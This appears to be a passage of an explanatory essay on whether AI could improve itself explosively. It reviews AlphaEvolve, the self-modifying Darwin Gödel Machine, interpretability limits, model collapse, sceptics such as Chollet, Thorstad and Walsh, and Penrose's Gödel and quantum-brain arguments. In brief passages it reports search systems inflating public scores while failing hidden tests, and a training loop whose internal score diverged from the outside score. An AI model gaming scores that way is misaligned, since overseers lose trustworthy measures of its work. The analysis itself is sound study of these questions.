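Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call this mixture "quasi-introspection", partly because a model has no access to its own weights while it runs, and the weights would be far too large to fit into the text it can take in at once. An agent can read and rewrite the ordinary code around the model, but that code is only part of the agent. They also warn that a model that reports being uncertain may just be repeating how people write about uncertainty.

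They present the claim that today's models fall below the threshold as an assessment of the architecture, not a proof. They also treat the tendency of self-improvement loops to level off as a sign that the models fall below it. That is weak evidence, because a loop can also level off when the easy improvements run out or when models degrade from training on their own output, and better introspection wouldn't fix either problem.

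### Improvement by trial and selection

Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, so improvement doesn't always require understanding. But natural selection took hundreds of millions of years, and an intelligence explosion would have to be much faster. Several recent systems gain speed by having a language model propose changes instead of generating them at random.

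The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each an attempt at the same problem. A language model alters some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores the new programs, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The new method also works on large matrices by treating them as nested 4×4 blocks. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) estimates that it multiplies N×N matrices in roughly N^2.792 operations, against about N^2.807 for Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve has also worked on scheduling jobs in data centres, on circuit design and on the low-level code that multiplies matrices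 on chips, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). Some of these tasks are part of running AI itself, and AlphaEvolve needed no insight into its own weights for any of them.

AlphaEvolve did need people to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to state and adjusting what the system rewarded, until it produced valid solutions. Selection can replace understanding why a program works, but somebody still has to understand the problem well enough to recognise a good answer.

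Search of this kind can also be wasteful. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 problems. The systems' most common edit was to adjust a numerical setting, although changes to the algorithm's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A typical run found a good solution and then made little further progress, and after 100 rounds the winning program usually had only four to six ancestors. Some gains were also illusory. On one programming contest problem, a system improved its public score while losing 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests.

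Better models seem to search less blindly. *Omokage* (2026), a study of how agents speed up scientific code on graphics chips, found that the newest models often replace the algorithm instead of just tuning it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon did this on five programs each and Claude Fable 5.2 on three, compared with at most two for other models from the same companies. In one case, the original program solved a set of equations in a long series of steps, each of which had to wait for the one before. Four models switched to a different method, which reaches the same solution only because the equations have a special structure. To do that, they needed to know some mathematics but nothing about themselves. When the program is the training code for a successor, this kind of knowledge is about the recipe for making that successor.

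### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that at least partly improves itself, whereas AlphaEvolve improves other programs. Their system uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's machine would require.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then takes a coding test. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

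After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. The original agent had solved 20%. A separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, roughly doubled the score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried the improved agents with other language models and on the test they had not evolved on:

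| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of the gains carried over, so the agents had not merely learned the quirks of one model or test. The last row is the exception, with a gain of less than five points. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. But the original agent was deliberately basic, which left plenty of room for improvements like these. The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the leading open-source agent designed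 by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

The language model's weights never changed. People also chose the tests and wrote the procedure for selecting agents, and the system couldn't alter either. The system had a full copy of the code around the model and understood it well enough to improve it, but had almost no information about how the model itself worked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training code and produce new models, which would be much closer to what AI companies do.

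Higher scores don't by themselves show that a system has become better at improving itself. In their survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress that a fixed procedure can produce better and better agents without becoming a better procedure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether their agents had become better improvers with a control run in which the original agent made all the modifications. Progress slowed much sooner. This is modest but direct evidence that the improved agents were also better improvers, and it matters more for recursive self-improvement than the rise from 20% to 50%.

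### How much anyone understands the weights

An engineer who understood a model's weights could find the cause of a weakness and repair it directly, which trial and error can't do. For years Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of models, aimed for a full understanding of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team saw pressing practical needs, such as finding out why models had misbehaved and detecting reasoning that they don't write down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

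Less complete methods are doing better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic describes a system in which one model puts a target model's internal activity into words and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activity. It can reveal some of what the target model is representing at a given moment, but not how to build a better model.

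Explanations of weights can also be convincing and wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to reflect social emotions, because it didn't correct for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An AI that used these methods on itself could get a plausible but wrong explanation of how it works.

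Some researchers are much more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one language model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the new figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. If it holds up, the parts of a neural network are far easier to understand than most people thought, though, as with the bird, one would still have to learn how they work together.

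Anthropic changed course in the same year that, by METR's estimate, its models began improving about twice as fast. That speed-up didn't require anyone to understand the models' weights.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued in 2011, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that a lack of understanding would delay the singularity he expected by 2045. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they said a singularity would require software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves wrote, in a passage quoted in Arnold Kling's blog post *The Complexity Brake*, that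 as scientists go deeper into a natural system, "we require more and more specialized knowledge", and theories grow ever more complicated.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scans. AI companies instead trained neural networks on data and got abilities that nobody could have programmed by hand, which supports his general point. The complexity brake fairly describes what happened to interpretability, but it slows AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on that kind of understanding.

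A related worry, which Sandberg lists as the bottleneck of software complexity, is that even an AI with full knowledge of itself might find its software too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel expected an AI to cope better than human programmers because it could connect directly to programming tools and to systems that check code. Coding agents now do much of this. The worry is also weaker than it was in 2011 because most of the complexity is now in the weights, which nobody has to write or edit by hand.

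Loosemore and Goertzel's fallback, if the software proved too hard, was faster hardware. But an AI that took this route would depend on chip-making, which is slow and has its own physical limits. Faster hardware also wouldn't improve the AI's judgement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested took six days to write two bad papers. If the agents and their experiments had run a thousand times faster, they would have produced the same papers in less than nine minutes.

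## Arguments that explosive self-improvement cannot happen

Some sceptics deny that anyone will build an AI good enough to start an intelligence explosion, while others expect such an AI but deny that an explosion would follow. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted that AI would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons to doubt that its intelligence would then grow explosively. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also grants human-level AI for the sake of argument and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

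### Denying the starting point

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, made up of the brain and body in their surroundings.
2. No mathematical model can predict such a system well enough to reproduce what it does.
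3. A computer can run only mathematical models.

If all three premises are true, no computer can match human intelligence. But an AI doesn't have to reproduce the brain to solve the problems that brains solve. Landgrebe and Smith also doubted that machines could learn such abilities from data, and one of their chapters, published a few months before ChatGPT appeared, argues that machines will not master human language. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that fluent text isn't mastery, but an explosion needs AI that is good at AI research, whether or not it understands language in their sense. Their second premise may still limit what a very intelligent AI could do, since such an AI would probably have trouble predicting an economy too.

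In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody will build human-level AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations, and who must find a program that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance would. They prove that any method that could always find such a program in a practical amount of time could also solve problems that most computer scientists think no practical method can solve.

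The proof concerns a method that always works, meaning one that works for every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out in reply that human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure. The proof doesn't show that it is one of the hard ones.

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a similar mistake in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky used coin tosses as a counterexample in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). If every sequence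 of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. In the real world, some sequences are more likely than others, so a thousand heads in a row is strong evidence about the next toss.

The physicist Roger Penrose also denies the starting point, but his reason is that human understanding depends on physics no ordinary computer can reproduce.

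The argument that AI cannot reach the starting point for explosive self-improvement looks weak in late 2026. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They failed at open-ended research, so a sceptic can still say that something essential is missing. But AI that falls short of people overall is already speeding up AI research, so an explosion would remain possible even if AI never matched people at everything.

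### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Chollet's better argument against an explosion is that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and the accumulated tools of a civilisation as well as on a brain. Someone born 10,000 years ago with the potential of a genius would never have learned to read, and would have had little to think about. Chollet believes that surroundings limit what people achieve today more than brains do. If so, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more, and AI would improve only as fast as civilisation does.

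Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, but he expects no explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out humans, who achieve far more than chimpanzees on the same planet. Chollet had pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. But Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career is little evidence of what a mind that much larger or faster could do. Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. An AI may well need experience, but not necessarily decades of it.

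Go is an unusually favourable case, however. Its rules are complete and simple, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of simulated games, each with a certain winner. Nobody has a simulator like that for treating patients or running a company. AI research is somewhere in between, because a training run gives a fairly clear result but takes time and chips. Chollet's argument is therefore strong for abilities that come from slow experience of the world, but much weaker for the technical skills that sustain self-improvement.

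Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks would cancel most of a speed-up. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to use ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. Even then, a year of progress would take only about a week.

Chollet also argues from the history of science, which he considers the closest thing to a self-improving AI that we can observe. Discoveries provide tools for making more discoveries, and research effort has grown enormously. Yet he estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He infers that self-improving systems tend to progress at a steady rate.

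Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, though he blames bureaucracy. He replies that the world economy also uses its own output to grow, and that it has grown exponentially. It is hard to say whether science or the economy is the fairer comparison. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence can't be reduced to a single linear quantity without arbitrary choices, and the same is probably true of progress in physics.

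AI research also differs from sciences such as physics because its discoveries can increase its own workforce. If a discovery lets AI run on less computing power, the same chips can run more AI researchers. So although the history of science is good evidence that research gets harder, it is poor evidence about what happens when the results of research add researchers.

### Thorstad on growth that has to last

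Thorstad argues that explosive self-improvement is unlikely, though he doesn't claim it is physically impossible. In his view, it would require accelerating growth across several orders of magnitude, such growth usually slows down, and nobody has given strong enough reasons to expect an exception.

Thorstad is right that the required growth is extreme. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such models with a famous 1960 extrapolation in which world population became infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

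Diminishing returns are one reason to expect self-improvement to slow down. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining discoveries are harder for any researcher to make, so replacing human researchers with AI doesn't solve the problem.

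Adding researchers might make up for falling research productivity. One of Thorstad's examples of such a fall is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Chip makers kept this up between 1971 and 2014 while their research productivity fell 18-fold. That fall was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also raised the researchers' output by an extra 14%, chip makers could have kept pace without expanding their research. If it had raised output by more than that, the doublings would have come faster each time.

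Diminishing returns determine how strong the feedback has to be for self-improvement to become explosive. To show that the feedback is too weak, a sceptic also needs an estimate of its actual strength, such as Naam's.

Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks, the parts of research that are hard to speed up. Bottlenecks do limit progress, but in Tadepalli's example, if only a tenth of research could not be sped up, research as a whole could still go ten times faster. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion.

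Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, works out a stricter version. He supposes that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test, but that each test takes the same time whoever chose it. Let r be the share of ideas that would work, and β the chance that the researcher spots a good one instead of picking at random. The next test then succeeds with probability

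β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten would work, a researcher with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better researcher is 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as good ideas get rarer, but it can never exceed 9 times (0.9 divided by 0.1). Slow tests also hold back everyone. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser took roughly 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

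This limit follows from assuming that intelligence only makes choices. A clever researcher can also invent a quicker test, run several at once or learn more from each result. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, although a large training run still takes months.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute has brought only steady gains. The argument is a good reason to distrust phrases like "1,000 times human intelligence". It is a weaker objection to the economic models, because Cunningham and colleagues already assume that each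 doubling of training compute adds only a fixed number of points.

Thorstad's objection is strongest against very long runs of acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic was published after he wrote, but it covers only one doubling of the pace. His standard is sometimes too demanding, though. Growth that speeds up for a while and then stops speeding up, as in the course Ord sketches, can still fit decades of progress into a few years. Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he had an extreme version in mind, and his claim isn't true of the more modest explosion that Chan and colleagues consider possible.

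### Walsh on launching points and ceilings

Walsh sees no reason to expect runaway growth in an AI's intelligence to begin at human level, though he allows that there may be a tipping point somewhere else. He asks which human the AI would have to beat, an average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Human intelligence is a range on a spectrum that begins with cockroaches and mice, and Copernicus and Darwin showed that people are less special than they had thought.

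Nothing about human intelligence makes it a natural trigger for explosive self-improvement. It is still reasonable to look for a change in the speed of progress when AI reaches human research ability, because people do the research that AI would take over.

Walsh also argues that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on speed alone, as Loosemore and Goertzel do in their fallback argument, but not to someone who starts with a machine that can already do research.

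Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. By 2016, neural networks had learned to recognise speech very well, but people had made every improvement to the learning algorithms. That is no longer true. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system that discovers new algorithms for training language models.

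Walsh's remaining doubts are about limits to improvement. Physical laws constrain every machine, and greater speed will not solve an undecidable problem, which is one that no program can answer correctly in every case. Intelligence itself may also have limits. Walsh accepts that people may not be near them, but says there is equally little reason to think the limits are far above us.

A ceiling on ability rules out an explosion only if it is low. MIRI compares the argument to calling a supernova harmless because its heat is finite. In Go, the ceiling turned out to be well above the best human players, though we can't infer from this where it is for AI research. Yampolskiy (2017) answered all six of Walsh's arguments and came to similar conclusions, but thought a singularity was more likely than Walsh did.

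### Systems that learn from themselves

The closed-loop objection has more experimental support. An AI that improves without outside help must learn from its own output or judge its own work. Its output contains mistakes and has less variety than the real world, and it tends to miss its own mistakes when judging its work. If each round passes these faults on to the next, the AI will get worse or, at best, stop improving.

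Variety can disappear when each new model learns from texts written by the last one. Suppose 1% of those texts contain a certain fact, and each model learns from 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 contains the fact is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, no later model can recover it.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

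When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original articles in the training data, the models deteriorated only slightly, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI can't learn from AI-generated text, as is sometimes claimed. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoid collapse if developers add each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. They cite a theoretical result that systems decline if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero, though nobody knows how small a share is enough to prevent this.

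Having a model judge its own work causes similar trouble. Training that rewards a model for confident answers reinforces its most confident mistakes. In another study that Chen and colleagues review, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without any outside check. The size of the changes fell by 55% over the ten rounds. A single outside check in the third round restored progress.

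In Chen and colleagues' view, every self-improvement loop depends on whether some signal can replace human judgement, and they rank these signals by reliability. Proof-checking programs are the most reliable because they don't accept false proofs. Tests that run a piece of code come next, since faulty code can still pass them. AI models acting as judges are less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answers is the least reliable. In general, researchers have demonstrated more improvement with more reliable signals.

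The objection that an AI cannot improve itself in a closed loop is much weaker than its supporters suppose, because much of AI research provides good feedback. For example, an experiment can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text that people wrote, without relying on the model's opinion. An AI that tests its ideas by running experiments is not in a closed loop, even if no person is involved.

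The most complete published example is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later phase of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the runs and selected what to keep, with no human in the loop. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of about 4,000. During the run, the system detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while the outside score stayed flat, so it began to count suspiciously high internal scores against a candidate. This is the kind of failure described in the closed-loop objection, and an outside score was enough to reveal it. But people had chosen the goal and what the system could try.

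Salvaggio objects that progress has been concentrated in areas where a computer can check the answers. He accepts that the gains in mathematics and programming are real, but doubts that they will spread to the other work that self-improvement requires. He also compares an isolated group of identically trained agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

Staff, customers and experiments keep supplying real laboratories with new information, so they are not isolated in this way. Computers can also check whether a change makes training cheaper, so the loop could speed up a great deal on checkable work alone. Salvaggio's argument is more convincing about how broad the resulting abilities would be and who would choose the direction of research.

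Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two parts. The first is judging whether a proposed project is sound. Researchers can now test models on this, and twelve leading models that assessed 1,099 research proposals were consistently too optimistic. The second is thinking of new questions and noticing when an old one is no longer worth pursuing. No benchmark exists for this. For now, people do most of this work. But Chen and colleagues point out that none of the impossibility results they review limits how much AI could achieve while people set the direction.

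### The claim that nobody has seen it happen

Other sceptics appeal to the historical record. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis wrote that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described sixty years earlier. He wrote that every experiment had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had come up with every major new design. He added that annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to about $250 billion since 2020, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

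Some of these arguments were weak even then. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described that May, had improved over a run of 80 rounds. Sixty years without an explosion is little evidence against one, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do any AI research.

New evidence has also appeared since El Louadi wrote. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that the smaller model's 81-page technical report doesn't mention this. El Louadi also relied on the absence of any acceleration in the trend lines, but METR later estimated an acceleration at Anthropic that began at about the time he was writing.

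His central claim, read strictly, is still true in December 2026. Nobody has publicly shown an AI that keeps improving itself over a long period, in an open-ended way, without people. In nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey, people still check the results. But in Tadepalli's model, an explosion doesn't require full automation.

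## Whether human-level intelligence needs a quantum or biological substrate

Most people who deny that anyone will build human-level AI object to the methods, such as learning from data, but Penrose argues that a conventional computer could not reach human-level intelligence whatever program it ran.

Nearly all AI researchers assume substrate independence, the idea that an ability depends on the computation and not on the material that carries it out. A chess program can choose the same moves on a phone as on a supercomputer, given enough time. If intelligence works this way, silicon can do whatever neurons do, although it may have to be very fast to keep up.

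### What computers can do in principle

In 1936, Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, holds that this machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. Logicians generally accept the thesis, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, people often confuse it with much stronger claims about what any physical object can do.

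Deutsch's 1985 version of the physical Church-Turing thesis holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so if Deutsch is right, a computer could in principle simulate one. His thesis sets no limit on how long that would take.

The physical thesis could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before. It would meet Ord's Zeno condition and finish infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it could work out whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do. The idea of such a machine is not contradictory, but nobody knows how to build one, and whether the laws of physics allow anything like it is an open question.

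A quantum computer can't compute anything that is uncomputable for an ordinary computer, because an ordinary computer can simulate it, though sometimes extremely slowly. The state of n qubits (the quantum equivalent of bits) can take 2^n numbers to describe, so describing 300 qubits can take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers may therefore make some calculations practical that would take an ordinary computer far too long.

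People who say that intelligence is "quantum" may mean any of these claims:

- The brain uses quantum computation.
- Any machine with human-level intelligence would have to use quantum computation.
- Human thought goes beyond anything that a computer, ordinary or quantum, can compute.

The brain could use quantum computation even if machines could reach human-level intelligence without it. If human thought is uncomputable, as Penrose holds, a quantum computer wouldn't be enough to reproduce it. Penrose expects an undiscovered part of quantum physics to explain how thought can be uncomputable.

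### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

Penrose's main argument comes from mathematics. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system S that can handle basic arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect means "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, G would be false, so S would have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, it can't prove G, which means G is true. Gödel's full proof needs only the weaker assumption that S is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

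The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against thinking machines in 1961. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a human mathematician is equivalent to some machine.
2. The theorems that the machine can produce are those of some formal system S.
3. S has a Gödel sentence G, which the machine can't prove.
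4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine can't, so the two are not equivalent.

Giving the machine G as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The standard reply is that step 4 assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If S is the mathematician's own reasoning, the mathematician can't prove its consistency either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas before Lucas published the argument.

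Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, but people don't believe every statement. He also suggested that we have to assume we are consistent in order to think at all. But that assumption could be false, since someone could hold contradictory beliefs for a lifetime without noticing.

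Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, although by supposition F′ captures my reasoning. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

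Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim that we can know our own reasoning is sound, and he argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. The history of mathematics also counts against it. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error in it for eleven years. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only the results they regard as "unassailably" true have to be sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what "unassailable" meant.

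Even a mathematician whose reasoning is sound might not be able to use the argument. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that one can construct a Gödel sentence only for a system one understands in detail. If people are machines, they may be too complicated to construct their own Gödel sentences. People also have limits similar to those of formal systems. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

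Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel favoured the first option, but the theorem doesn't rule out the second.

### The proposal about microtubules

If thought is uncomputable, something in the brain must do what no computer can. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* dismisses the Gödel argument as a "thoroughly dead horse" but rightly treats Penrose's ideas about the brain as a separate matter, since the brain could be a quantum computer even if the argument fails. But critics such as Chalmers and McDermott see little reason to think the brain is one without the Gödel argument.

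Penrose developed his account of the brain with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist. Their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide that help cells keep their shape. The tube walls are made of a protein called tubulin. Penrose and Hameroff propose that a tubulin molecule can be in a superposition, a quantum state that combines two slightly different shapes, and that many tubulins compute together in a shared quantum state.

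In standard quantum theory, contact with the surroundings destroys the observable effects of a superposition, a process called decoherence. Penrose thinks superpositions can also collapse by themselves because of gravity. His rule for the time this takes is

t = ħ / E_G

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics, and E_G is the gravitational energy involved in separating the two versions of the mass. The more matter a superposition contains, the sooner it collapses. Penrose and Hameroff identify each collapse with a moment of conscious experience. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* explains that, under the theory, no computable process can reproduce these events. This is how the theory is supposed to account for mathematical insight.

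*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Hameroff and Penrose at first assumed the quantum state lasts 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat about 40 times a second. This required about 20 billion tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain, to share the state. In 2014 they began to use much shorter times, such as a ten-millionth of a second. A state that brief is easier to sustain, but it has to include about 10^15 tubulins, roughly 50,000 times as many. The theory also has to explain how events that happen ten million times a second produce thoughts that take a few tenths of a second. Penrose and Hameroff suggest that slightly different vibrations interfere to produce slower ones, as two notes almost in tune produce an audible beat.

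### How long a quantum state could last

Whether the brain can perform quantum computation depends on how long a superposition can survive in warm, wet tissue. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimated this time for neurons and for microtubules.

When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions (charged atoms) cross its outer membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, each of those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with another particle is enough to end an ion's superposition, because the other particle's path then depends on where the ion was. Tegmark calculated that with a million ions and constant collisions, the neuron's superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds. Even a single ion's superposition would last only about 10^-14 seconds.

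For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance travelling along the tube in a superposition of two positions. The pull of the nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. Brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer. He concluded that the brain computes in a non-quantum way.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, accepted that superpositions of whole neurons were unlikely but objected that Penrose and Hameroff had never proposed a travelling disturbance. In the Penrose-Hameroff theory, the two versions of a tubulin molecule differ only by the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times less than the 24 nanometres Tegmark had assumed. A smaller difference makes the superposition harder for the surroundings to disturb. Hagan and colleagues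 also changed how the formula treats tubulin's electric charge and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. They calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They added that a gel of the protein actin might shield bundles of microtubules, which would extend this to 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds.

| Time | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and resting (Tegmark) | 10^-20 |
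| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10^-13 |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| The same, with shielding by actin gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Time the theory originally required | 2.5 × 10^-2 |
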